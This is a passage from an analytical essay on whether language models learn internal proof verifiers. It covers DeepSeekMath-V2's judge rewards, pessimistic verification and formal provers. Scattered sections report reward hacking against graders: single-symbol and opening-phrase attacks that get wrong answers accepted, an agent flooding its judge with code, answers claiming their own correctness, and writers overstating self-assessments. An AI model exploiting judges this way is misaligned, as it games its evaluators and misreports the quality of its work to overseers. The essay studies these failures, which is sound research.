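The clearest evidence of shortcuts comes from changes that have nothing to do with logic and so shouldn't affect an internal verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors by automatic graders, describes attacks that use a single symbol or a generic opening phrase to get wrong answers accepted. These raised the rate of wrong acceptances to an average of 81 percent for Llama-3-70B, 15 percent for GPT-4o and 6 percent for OpenAI's o1. The review also describes a model trained to score well with a grader of reasoning steps. The model lost 43 percent of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its answers.

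In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) searched eight flawed proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then had a small model judge the sentences containing them. This check of surface wording caught an unjustified claim in four of the eight proofs. It missed the others because they used no such phrase, for example, when a proof applied a real theorem outside its conditions. Catching that kind of error requires checking whether the theorem's conditions hold in the proof.

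Accepting too many proofs is weaker evidence that a model is using a shortcut, because a model that checks some kinds of step reliably and misses others would also tend to accept too many. If it checks 30 steps properly and overlooks an error in the thirty-first, it accepts the proof. To reject a valid proof, it has to find fault with a sound step.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results support this reading. Its verdicts were 97 percent correct in Arkoudas and Batzoglou's tests, where proofs cited explicit rules, but it rejected only 49 percent of the invalid proofs in AdvancedMathBench. The AdvancedMathBench set was deliberately confusing and used more advanced mathematics, so the comparison is loose. Still, unjustified leaps, which are harder to judge than whether a step matches a stated rule, were the most common error in the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted there, accounting for 51 of 112.

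Some disagreements may come from different standards for what counts as a correct proof. Kong and colleagues count a proof as incorrect even if its only error is small and fixable, so a model that notices a notation slip but considers it harmless will seem to have accepted an invalid proof. Models can also reject valid proofs by demanding every routine detail. Stricter instructions could change the balance between these errors, but changing the threshold alone would not give GPT-5.5-xhigh high accuracy on both valid and invalid proofs.

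Human graders also disagree. Ospanov and colleagues cite about 90 percent agreement between experts who mark competition proofs as either right or wrong. GPT-5.5-xhigh's two rates in AdvancedMathBench average 76 percent. Experts might agree less often on proofs chosen to be confusing, so the gap between 76 and 90 percent is only a rough guide to how much of the error is the model's.

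## What does training a model to judge proofs achieve?

Kong and colleagues improved a proof judge with about 2,000 expert annotations. Shao, Luo and colleagues trained one model both to judge prose proofs and to write them, using the judge's scores as the writer's reward. Their paper, *DeepSeekMath-V2*, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, describes the rewards in enough detail to work through.

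### How DeepSeek trained the judge

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had an earlier DeepSeek model write and refine proofs. Experts scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error got 0. The judge then learned by reinforcement learning to write an analysis of a proof and end it with a score. If s is the experts' score and s′ the judge's, its reward was

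R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|),

where R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the experts gave 0 to the earlier proof that divides by *a* without showing that *a* is not zero. The judge's reward is 1 if it scores the proof 0, 0.5 if it scores it 0.5, and 0 if it scores it 1. But the reward is also 1 if the judge scores the proof 0 because of an imaginary mistake in line 3. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had experts rate the judge's analyses and trained a second judge, the *meta-verifier*, to predict those ratings. It checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Its rating, R_meta, became a third factor in the first judge's reward, so the reward for inventing a fault is 0 if the meta-verifier rates the analysis 0.

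The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The improvement could be smaller than it looks, because the ratings came from the second judge, and training had rewarded the first judge for getting high ratings from the second judge.

The score reward also treats wrong acceptances and wrong rejections alike. If the judge estimates that a proof has a 60 percent chance of deserving 1 and a 40 percent chance of deserving 0, the expected reward is 0.6 for answering 1, 0.5 for answering 0.5 and 0.4 for answering 0, so the best choice is to accept. This formula therefore doesn't push the judge towards the near-soundness that an internal verifier would need.

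### How the judge rewards the writer

The writer started from the judge's weights. When Shao and colleagues asked a model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the writer for its self-assessment as well as its proof:

R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z), with R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta.

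Here R_Y and s are both the judge's score for the proof, and s′ is the score the writer gives its own proof. The table shows the reward when the layout is right and the second judge gives the self-assessment full marks.

| Judge's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 + 0 = 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
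| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting that a proof has failed earns 0.24 more than claiming success, and repairing the proof earns far more than either. But these rewards depend on the judge being right. If the judge misses an error, the writer earns less by reporting it than by claiming success. For example, if the judge overlooks the division by zero and gives the proof 1, a writer that reports the flaw earns 0.76 and a writer that claims success earns 1.

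As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the judge needed new labels. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling:

1. The judge analyses each new proof several times.
2. The second judge reviews every analysis that reports a fault, also several times, and a majority decides whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive this review, the proof gets that score.
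4. If no analysis finds a real fault, the proof gets 1. Experts label the remaining cases, or the researchers discard them.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but they don't give the rate of agreement in the main text.

### The contest results and their graders

For contest problems, the final model generated 64 proofs, analysed each 64 times, and used the criticisms to write better ones. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 analyses, for at most 16 rounds. It fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest. Its Putnam score was 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts not named in the paper graded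 these proofs, so the results are less independent than scores from the contests' own graders.

DeepSeek's own judge scored the other results, which included the comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems. It also scored a test on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 olympiad, where proofs improved over successive rounds of self-criticism. A writer trained to raise this judge's scores would do well on both tests even if some of its gains were only in those scores.

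Shao and colleagues report that the model's proofs for the contest problems it fully solved passed all 64 analyses, and that the model usually identified the real faults in its other attempts. This is encouraging, but only four of the 24 problems remained unsolved, so there were very few chances to see the model accept a wrong proof.

### Checking in writing or in the weights?

The reward requires a written analysis, and the model can use up to 128,000 tokens per attempt, so its success could come from checking the proof in writing. Shao and colleagues report no test in which the model scores a proof before writing any analysis, and no results on matched pairs of valid and invalid proofs.

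DeepSeek also reports no run without the self-assessment reward. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained an NVIDIA model with a reward largely copied from DeepSeek's, but set the weight of self-assessment to zero. Their system still reached the gold threshold at the 2026 olympiad, so a system can reach this level without a reward for honest self-assessment. But it differs from DeepSeek's in too many ways to show how much that reward contributed to DeepSeek's results.

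One accident of training comes close to testing a judge without a scratchpad. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained judges with 8 to 32 billion parameters and rewarded only the final verdict. Early in training, the judges tended to accept proofs in a few words and reject them at length. One common training method gives each token of a short response more weight, so it strengthened the short acceptances. The judge's analyses shrank until some were nearly empty, but its reward still looked good, so it had apparently learned to earn reward with little written checking. Since even random verdicts are right about half the time, this could reflect a shortcut as easily as an internal check. The researchers treated it as a failure and changed the weighting to prevent it.

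### Do trained judges transfer?

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge proofs, rewarding correct verdicts on about 3,000 human-labelled proofs from the Open Proof Corpus. They then tested it on 204 proofs from other contests and on solutions to 19 hard problems with whole-number answers. Half of those solutions had the right answer. The table gives percentages, and each verdict is the majority of five attempts.

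| Judge | Accepted proofs that were valid | Valid proofs accepted | Accepted solutions with the right answer | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.9 | 100.0 | 60.4 | 67.4 |
| After training | 54.0 | 94.6 | 62.6 | 17.2 |
| Stricter prompt, no training | 57.6 | 87.1 | 64.9 | 15.5 |

Training more than doubled the share of accepted proofs that were valid. On the numerical problems, the trained judge accepted far fewer solutions, but those it accepted were hardly more likely to have the right answer. More than a third of them had wrong answers and so must contain errors. The judge also accepted few of the solutions with right answers, but this is less damaging because a right answer can follow from bad reasoning.

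Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge learned to notice stylistic features, such as missing justifications, and became better calibrated without reasoning better about the mathematics. The last row of the table supports this, because a stricter prompt had much the same effect as training.

The training data also contained shortcuts. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that rejects any proof whose problem contains the word "triangle" and accepts the rest only if they contain three hyphens in a row. The rule classified 65 percent of the corpus's test proofs correctly, more than GPT-4.1 did. It works because language models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, use hyphens to separate sections.

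Training on this corpus can even make a judge worse on other proofs. The corpus's creators trained an eight-billion-parameter judge that scored 82 percent on the corpus. When Yang and colleagues tested it on 238 proofs of their own, it scored 65 percent, while the model it was built from scored 72 percent. This means part of what the judge had learned was specific to the corpus.

*ProofVerifier* used more varied data. Its 20,904 examples included proofs with subtle gaps, which the researchers made by removing key steps and having a model fill them in. The table gives accuracy in percent for the judge with eight billion parameters.

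| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 238 held-out proofs | 71.6 | 76.8 |
| Open Proof Corpus | 70.8 | 75.7 |
| ProofBench, another set of contest proofs | 59.3 | 67.5 |
| Held-out proofs rewritten in forum style | 56.7 | 58.2 |
| The same in textbook style | 65.2 | 68.5 |
| The same in the style of a research article | 65.0 | 67.5 |

The gains carried over to both outside collections. The paper's breakdown by type of error implies that, on the held-out proofs, the trained judge rejected about 57 percent of the invalid ones, up from 44, and still accepted about 90 percent of the valid ones, so it had not merely become stricter. When the researchers removed the variety in how they generated the proofs, accuracy fell to 69.9 percent, below the untrained model's.

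Rewriting the proofs in a different style lowered the trained judge's score by 8 to 19 points, which is harder to reconcile with an internal verifier. Some rewrites may have omitted or damaged a step, in which case part of that decline would be legitimate. Even so, training raised the score by only 1.5 to 3.3 points on the rewritten proofs, compared with 5.2 on the originals.

These studies suggest that training improves the judgments a model writes out, more reliably when the examples are varied, and that part of the improvement depends on presentation. Neither DeepSeek's results nor the transfer tests show that any of the improvement happens within a single forward pass.

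### Accepting only unanimous verdicts

DeepSeek's search accepted a proof only if it passed all 64 analyses. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this rule by itself in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. Pessimistic verification checks a proof several times and rejects it if any check finds an error.

Suppose one pass accepts a valid proof with probability t and rejects an invalid one with probability r. If the n passes are independent, then

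- the chance of accepting a valid proof is tⁿ
- the chance of rejecting an invalid proof is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

If the passes were independent, the rule would catch nearly every error but also reject most valid proofs. Going by the single-pass results of the judge that Kong and colleagues trained, eight independent passes would accept 19 percent of the valid proofs and reject almost all the invalid ones. But the judge actually accepted 79 percent of the valid proofs and rejected 85 percent of the invalid ones under this rule.

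The passes are correlated because they use the same weights, prompt and proof, and differ only in the random choice of tokens. Each proof i has its own probability pᵢ of being accepted in a single pass. The share of proofs accepted in all n passes is the average of pᵢⁿ, which is usually much larger than the nth power of the average pᵢ. If a model always accepts four valid proofs in five and never accepts the fifth, extra passes reject no more valid proofs. By the same reasoning, an error that the model never detects gets through any number of passes. An error that it detects in 5 percent of passes would get through 64 passes only about 4 percent of the time.

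Huang and colleagues measured a judge's quality by the harmonic mean of its true positive and true negative rates. On 300 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, GPT-5-mini scored 0.78 with one pass and 0.87 with 12. If the passes had been independent, its score would have fallen to about 0.55, because they would have rejected most of the valid proofs. A majority vote hardly changed the results. That makes sense if a model usually misses a given error, since the vote then overrules the one pass that found it.

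Their best method, *progressive* verification, checks the whole proof, then each half, then smaller parts, and stops when it finds an error. With at most seven checks per proof, GPT-5-mini scored 0.85 using about a fifth of the tokens needed for 12 full passes. It accepted 86 percent of valid proofs, down from 92 percent with one pass, and rejected 84 percent of invalid ones. Reading each part closely evidently catches some errors that rereading the whole proof misses. In a system that repeatedly revises its proofs, Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points on the 2025 olympiad problems without verification, 17 with 12 full passes and 22 with the progressive method, according to the researchers' own grading.

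Judging a proof step by step can also lead a model to reject more valid proofs, because each step is another chance to find an error that isn't there. Mahdavi and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b judge every step separately and accept a proof only if all its steps passed. The share of accepted proofs that were valid rose from 74 to 89 percent, but the share of valid proofs accepted fell from 79 to 36 percent.

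Some apparent false alarms come from mistakes in the labels. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 cases where GPT-5-mini had rejected a supposedly valid proof. Ten of the proofs had a critical error that the graders had missed, six had a minor error, and four had no real fault. For a smaller Qwen model, 18 of 20 rejections had no basis. Requiring unanimity therefore suits judges that seldom invent faults. DeepSeek's second judge was meant to discourage invented faults.

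### Blind spots and flattery

A judge trained on scores learns to predict those scores, including the mistaken ones. Balcan and colleagues' sample bounds assume correct labels, so they don't cover this problem. *ProofVerifier* kept only proofs on which five verdicts from three language models agreed, and human auditors agreed with the labels about 94 percent of the time. An error that all three models miss would enter such a dataset as a valid step. DeepSeek's automatic labelling has the same weakness, since it gives a proof full marks if no pass finds a fault. More passes help with errors that the judge sometimes detects, but errors it never detects still enter its training data as valid steps.

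A stronger judge can also accept flawed proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs that the weager gpt-oss-120b had helped produce for two hard problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. Neither giving GPT-5 a reference solution nor taking a majority vote over five attempts fixed this.

The 2026 olympiad provided a rare comparison with official graders. Moshkov and colleagues entered a system that accepted a proof during its search only if all 16 judgements gave it full marks. It scored 30 of 42 points, with full credit on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Its own judges had estimated about 32 points, as did a separate jury of models that the researchers consulted afterwards. The overestimate was small, but both scored the same two problems too high, which Moshkov and colleagues attribute to a shared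 blind spot. The judges' ranking was still informative. In a longer search after the contest, they scored a new proof of Problem 6 above the submitted one, and independent mathematicians gave the new proof four points out of seven.

A blind spot matters more when a writer trains against the judge and can learn to exploit it. The clearest measured cases come from outside proof writing:

- In experiments reported with *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to insert increasingly complex code into its output. This overwhelmed the language model that judged it and produced false acceptances, until the researchers added a check on style.
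- *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that answers could get high scores by asserting their own correctness. Late in one training run, all eight answers to a question got full marks for 41 percent of questions, so the judge's scores no longer distinguished between them.
- In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models had to infer general rules from labelled examples. After training, they produced outputs that satisfied the verifier without the reasoning the task was meant to require.

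Training against a learned judge doesn't always go wrong so visibly. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs, using a 20-billion-parameter judge with a detailed marking scheme for each problem. The smaller model's scores on two proof benchmarks rose along with its training reward. Moshkov and colleagues saw the same pattern when GPT-5.5 evaluated their model during training. Agreement with a separate judge rules out tricks that work on only one judge, but not errors that both judges miss. In the 2026 contest, only the human graders found such errors.

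## How much would an internal verifier improve proof writing?

A verifier can help a model write proofs in three ways. It can stop bad steps as the model writes them, pick the valid proofs out of a batch of finished attempts, and decide which attempts to reward during training. Models already check their work in writing, so an internal verifier is useful only for what it adds to those written checks.

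### Catching errors during writing

Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability e, a verifier catches and repairs a share c of the errors, and the proof has n steps. If errors are independent, the chance that the finished proof is sound is

(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ.

If a model without a verifier makes an error in 1 percent of steps, a 100-step proof is sound about 37 percent of the time. A verifier that catches 90 percent of the errors raises this to about 90 percent. For a 1,000-step proof, the same verifier raises the chance from about 1 in 23,000 to 37 percent. The model can therefore write proofs ten times as long with the same reliability.

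The gain is smaller if written checking already works well. If written checking catches 80 percent of errors, the 100-step proof is sound 82 percent of the time, and an internal verifier that raised the share of errors caught to 90 percent would add only 8 or 9 points.

The formula assumes that any surviving error ruins the proof, that every repair works and that the verifier never rejects a valid step. It also assumes that all errors are equally easy to catch, which is unlikely when the writer and the verifier share a network. If that assumption held, a second pass would bring the chance of a sound proof to 99 percent. In practice, the second pass would still miss errors that come from a misunderstanding the writer and the verifier share.

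False alarms do less harm when a model is writing a proof than when it is judging a finished one. A verifier that wrongly rejects 2 percent of valid steps interrupts a 100-step proof about twice, and the model can usually write the step another way. It fails to complete the proof only if a rejected step has no substitute.

The benefit also depends on when the verifier checks the proof. If a model makes an error in 1 percent of steps and a perfect verifier checks each step as it is written, the model writes about 101 steps to finish a 100-step proof. If the verifier checks only complete proofs and the model starts again after each failure, the model writes about 273 steps. For a 1,000-step proof, the figures are about 1,010 and 23 million. A verifier that identifies the faulty line avoids most of this extra work, because the model can keep everything before that line.

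### Choosing among finished attempts

Suppose a model writes 100 proofs of a theorem, 20 of them valid, and a judge accepts 78.9 percent of the valid proofs and rejects 73.3 percent of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5-xhigh achieved these rates on Kong and colleagues' deliberately confusing proofs. The judge would accept about 16 valid proofs and 21 invalid ones, so about 42 percent of the accepted proofs would be valid. Picking at random from the accepted proofs, rather than from all 100, would roughly double the chance of getting a valid one, but the pick would still be more likely to be invalid than valid.

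Before the judge's verdict, the odds that an attempt is valid are 1 to 4. The judge accepts 78.9 percent of valid proofs and 26.7 percent of invalid ones, so acceptance multiplies those odds by 78.9/26.7, or about 3. For 95 percent of accepted proofs to be valid, acceptance would have to multiply the odds by 76, to 19 to 1. To do that with the same true positive rate, a judge could accept only about 1 percent of invalid proofs, instead of 27 percent.

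| Valid attempts out of 100 | Accepted proofs that are valid | False acceptance rate needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6% | 0.08% |
| 20 | 42% | 1% |
| 50 | 75% | 4% |
| 80 | 92% | 17% |

A fallible judge is therefore least useful on the hardest problems, where few attempts succeed. The table uses the same rates for the judge on every problem, though the rates would probably be better on less confusing proofs.

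Writing more proofs does not make up for a fallible judge. With a perfect verifier and a 20 percent success rate, ten independent attempts have an 89 percent chance of producing a proof known to be valid, and further attempts push that chance towards 100 percent. With the fallible judge, more attempts make it more likely that something passes, but a randomly chosen accepted proof still has a 42 percent chance of being valid.

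Requiring four independent acceptances would be enough to reach 95 percent, but it would reject about three in five valid proofs. In practice, repeated checks tend to miss the same errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a number theory manuscript in which Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex found no error in 12 rounds of review. OSVerify, a system in which one agent proposes errors and another tests whether they are real, then found one while running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OSVerify's own developers selected this case, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

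False acceptance also happens outside benchmarks. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI published its attempts at the ten First Proof problems in February 2026, and that experts later judged one attempt incorrect even though the company had been confident in it.

### Rewarding attempts in training

With the same 100 attempts and the same judge, 58 percent of the proofs that earn a reward are invalid. Training can still favor valid proofs, because reinforcement learning usually compares each attempt's reward with the average. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection 0, the average reward is 0.37. Valid attempts average 0.79, which is 0.42 above that, and invalid ones average 0.27, which is 0.10 below it. A perfect judge would put valid attempts 0.80 above the average and invalid ones 0.20 below, so the fallible judge's signal is about half as strong.

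This changes if the judge's mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose five of the 80 invalid attempts use a trick that the judge always accepts, while its overall rates stay the same. Each of those five earns a reward of 1, which is 0.63 above the average, so training reinforces the trick more strongly than a valid proof.

Even a perfect verifier can reward only the proofs that the writer produces. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a batch of 64 contains a valid proof about 0.6 percent of the time. In every other batch, all attempts score zero, so the verdicts give no reason to prefer one over another. A verifier that scores individual steps would provide more information, but a valid step may not bring the proof closer to completion.

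An internal verifier would also be less practical than an outside checker as a source of rewards. Developers would have to extract its verdict from the network. Because the verifier and the writer share weights, each update to the writer could also change the verifier, whereas an outside checker stays fixed while the model trains.

### Checking a proof and finding one

If ten valid steps are available at each point and a proof takes 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ valid sequences of that length. A perfect verifier accepts them all, including those that never reach the theorem. The earlier proof of A → A shows how little checking validity helps in choosing steps. Its first line is a 33-symbol instance of the axiom scheme S. There are infinitely many other valid first lines, and the goal doesn't make this one the obvious choice.

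Logicians make this question precise by asking whether a proof system is *automatizable*, meaning that some algorithm can find a proof of any provable formula in time polynomial in the length of the formula and of its shortest proof. The algorithm may take a long time on a theorem that has only long proofs, but not vastly longer than it would take to write the shortest one down.

Bonet, Pitassi and Raz proved in 2000 that Frege systems are not automatizable unless there is an efficient way to factor a certain class of large integers, the products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Much of modern cryptography relies on factoring being hard. Their proof uses a key-exchange scheme, but an encrypted bit shows the idea:

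1. Someone encrypts a bit, either 0 or 1, as a message z. The message determines the bit, but reading it without the secret key is infeasible.
2. One formula states that some key shows z to be an encryption of 0, and another states the same for 1. Both cannot be true, and for a suitable scheme a Frege system has a short proof that they conflict.
3. Suppose the bit is 1. Substituting the real key into that short proof gives a short proof that z does not encrypt 0.
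4. An efficient proof finder would find a proof of this without knowing the key, since a short one exists. If the bit is 0, there is no such proof to find.
5. An eavesdropper could therefore learn the bit by running the proof finder and seeing whether it succeeds within a fixed time.

Checking a Frege proof is in TC0, so it doesn't require a network whose depth grows with the proof, whereas an efficient way to find a proof in every case would break encryption. The result covers only the worst case, and its formulas encode cryptography, so it doesn't show that the theorems mathematicians care about are equally hard. But it applies to any prover, so even a perfect internal verifier could not make a model an efficient prover for all Frege theorems unless factoring these integers is easy. In a language as expressive as Lean's, no algorithm can even decide in every case whether a proof exists.

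The same difference appears in research agents. Liu describes Rethlas, which alternates between writing a proof and checking it in prose. With GPT-5.5, it produced a correct proof about algebraic groups in 44 minutes, where GPT-5.5 Pro alone had produced a wrong one. Liu still considers such a loop insufficient for research. A later system, Danus, gives a group of agents a shared graph of verified facts, and its successor, Pharos, adds a board of possible routes and numerical tools. Pharos found a new proof of a conjecture of Hartshorne in 20 hours with GPT-6 Astra, while the model alone failed even with an expert's guidance. These are again selected successes, but the features added in the later systems mostly help decide where to search.

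### Provers that already have a perfect checker

Systems that write formal proofs show how much perfect checking achieves by itself. GPT-f, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, used a transformer to propose proof steps in Metamath, a formal language with a very small checker. HyperTree Proof Search, from Meta in 2022, added a search that used the results of earlier attempts to choose which goals to work on next. GPT-f proved 56.5 percent of a held-out set of Metamath theorems. HyperTree Proof Search proved 65.4 percent, rising to 82.6 percent when the model also trained on its own attempts at those theorems. Both systems had perfect checking, so the improvement came from better search and from training. The checker contributed indirectly, because the training used it to identify successful proofs.

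AlphaProof followed a similar plan with Lean. At the 2024 olympiad, after people had translated the problems into formal language, it solved three of them. Some solutions took up to three days. It did not solve the two combinatorics problems, and more checking would not have changed that.

The more recent *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models on 200 problems from graduate textbooks and exams, each stated in both prose and Lean. The models could search Lean's mathematical library and run code, and had up to 40 turns to submit a proof that the kernel accepted.

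| Model | Problems solved (%) | Average cost per problem (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33.5 | 1.34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.5 | 1.26 |
| GPT-5 | 17.0 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13.5 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no extended reasoning | 8.0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, extended reasoning | 3.0 | 0.13 |

The best model failed on two-thirds of the problems even though it could use a perfect checker while it worked. Models that ran code more often tended to do better, since they could see what was wrong after each run, but the correlation was modest. GPT-5 did comparatively well with very few runs, while Grok 4.1 Fast ran a lot of code and solved only 4 percent of the problems. Models often failed by repeatedly searching the library for lemmas that do not exist.

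All these models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score much higher. The scores also reflect both the difficulty of finding an argument and the difficulty of expressing it in Lean, and Ravi and colleagues don't settle which matters more. A verifier for prose proofs would not require Lean, so the results may understate how much perfect checking would help a model that writes in prose.

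### What the kernel leaves unchecked

A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement is the intended one, so Ravi and colleagues had a second person review every problem. They also rejected any submission that introduced a new axiom.

One sample problem from the benchmark shows how easily a problem's prose and Lean versions can differ. The prose problem is to prove a result about a non-negative function on sets, but the Lean version omits the non-negativity condition. The difference is harmless here because the more general theorem is also true. If that theorem had been false, no prover could have solved the problem, and the failure would have looked like a lack of ability.

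The opposite mistake makes a problem too easy. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) checks for this by having an AI auditor look for an unexpectedly simple proof or disproof, which would suggest a faulty translation. A Lean project can also compile with its main theorem unproved, because Lean accepts the placeholder "sorry" in place of a missing proof. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) warns that a central theorem may depend on a "sorry" indirectly, or that the code may prove something weaker than the project's paper claims. Its auditing tool uses separate software to trace which results have proofs and a language model only to judge whether the statements match, so an error by the model cannot make an unproved theorem count as proved.

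Even when a Lean proof establishes the right statement, the prose proof it supposedly translates may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead, and Lean accepted the result.

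Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and obtains its bound from a different series. They make no claim about whether the prose proof is correct. Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

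Internal translation carries the same risk of repairing a bad proof in the process. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a program ever stops. This worst-case claim about arbitrary text rules out a translator that is always faithful, but careful authors can avoid most ambiguity.

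### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. If each family corresponds to one problem, the release covers about 9 percent of the problems attempted. Better checking could remove errors from the released manuscripts or recover valid proofs that OpenAI had discarded, but it could not supply proofs that the model never found.

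About 42 percent of the main results in OpenAI's repository have Lean proofs, according to the repository figures reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors, and experts found one almost immediately. A day after releasing the manuscripts, the company withdrew three of them because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

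Liu reports that OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts within days. The revised and withdrawn manuscripts together make up about 2 percent of the release. The true share with errors is probably higher, because few people have had time to read the proofs closely and some are hard to follow. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown one of the papers away as unintelligible.

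When Liu's collaborators ran OSVerify with GPT-6 Astra on 11 of the preprints, it found mistakes in every one. This claim comes from the tool's developers, and mistakes can include slips that are easy to fix. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, though some may contain serious errors. Infobae reports that he is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs, which are the majority.

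The formalised results have a different problem, which is that the Lean statement may not match the manuscript's. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) points to a manuscript that requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex (a shape assembled from points, edges and triangles), but its Lean version omits this requirement. OpenAI's documentation acknowledges the difference. Dropping a condition from a theorem's assumptions strengthens the theorem, but dropping one from its conclusion weakens it, so a reader has to compare the two statements to know what the kernel has verified.

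A proof that passes the kernel can also be longer than it needs to be. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 of OpenAI's Lean projects with Lean's main library. In OpenAI's collection, 40 percent of the proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, versus 13 percent in the library. The kernel accepts redundant steps, so training a model only to satisfy it does little to encourage proofs that people can follow.

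Without a kernel, OpenAI still relies on people to check proofs. In late October it announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous open problem, but it withheld the 1,147-page proof. Five physicists are to decide what to do with the proof, and Hindustan Times reports that they first want to be convinced it is correct.

A very long proof needs a verifier that almost never misses an error. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. According to Liu, he released it as a Lean formalisation that is reportedly 17 million lines long. If an internal verifier missed an average of one fatal error per million lines, and the errors were independent, a proof of that length would have about a 1 in 24 million chance of being sound.

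## Does success at proofs show that models can learn hard-to-verify tasks?

The LessWrong exchange behind the verifier hypothesis was mainly about how general OpenAI's training method was. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can grade the answers, but much useful work, such as planning an experiment, has no such grader. A method that taught a model to write prose proofs without one might work on those tasks too. In his announcement, which the thread *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* reproduces, Wei wrote that progress on long proofs required going beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards" and that his team had done this with general-purpose methods.

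The commenter replied that proofs are a poor example of a hard-to-verify task, because software can in principle check them. The commenter cared about how models act as agents in real-world conditions, and olympiad proofs seemed to give no evidence of that. Another participant answered that Brown had only meant "substantially harder to verify" than a numerical answer or a program with test cases. This participant agreed that some questions are far harder to verify, such as those on which experts still disagree after years, and had no strong view on whether the method would work on other tasks that experts can judge reliably in a few hours.

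OpenAI's description was fair on that narrower reading. Epoch AI had noted before the contest that the reinforcement learning behind models' mathematical ability relied heavily on problems with short answers. The commenter's question about other tasks is still unanswered.

### The argument and its weak points

The commenter's reasoning can be written as three premises and a conclusion. The third premise is implicit in the original.

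1. Proofs are easy to verify in principle, by translating them into a formal language and running a theorem verifier.
2. Training on proofs can exploit this property, and the "correct" way for gradient descent to do so is to build an internal verifier.
3. What a model learns this way does not help with tasks that have no formal check.
4. So success at proofs does not distinguish a general method from one that works only where answers are easy to verify underneath.

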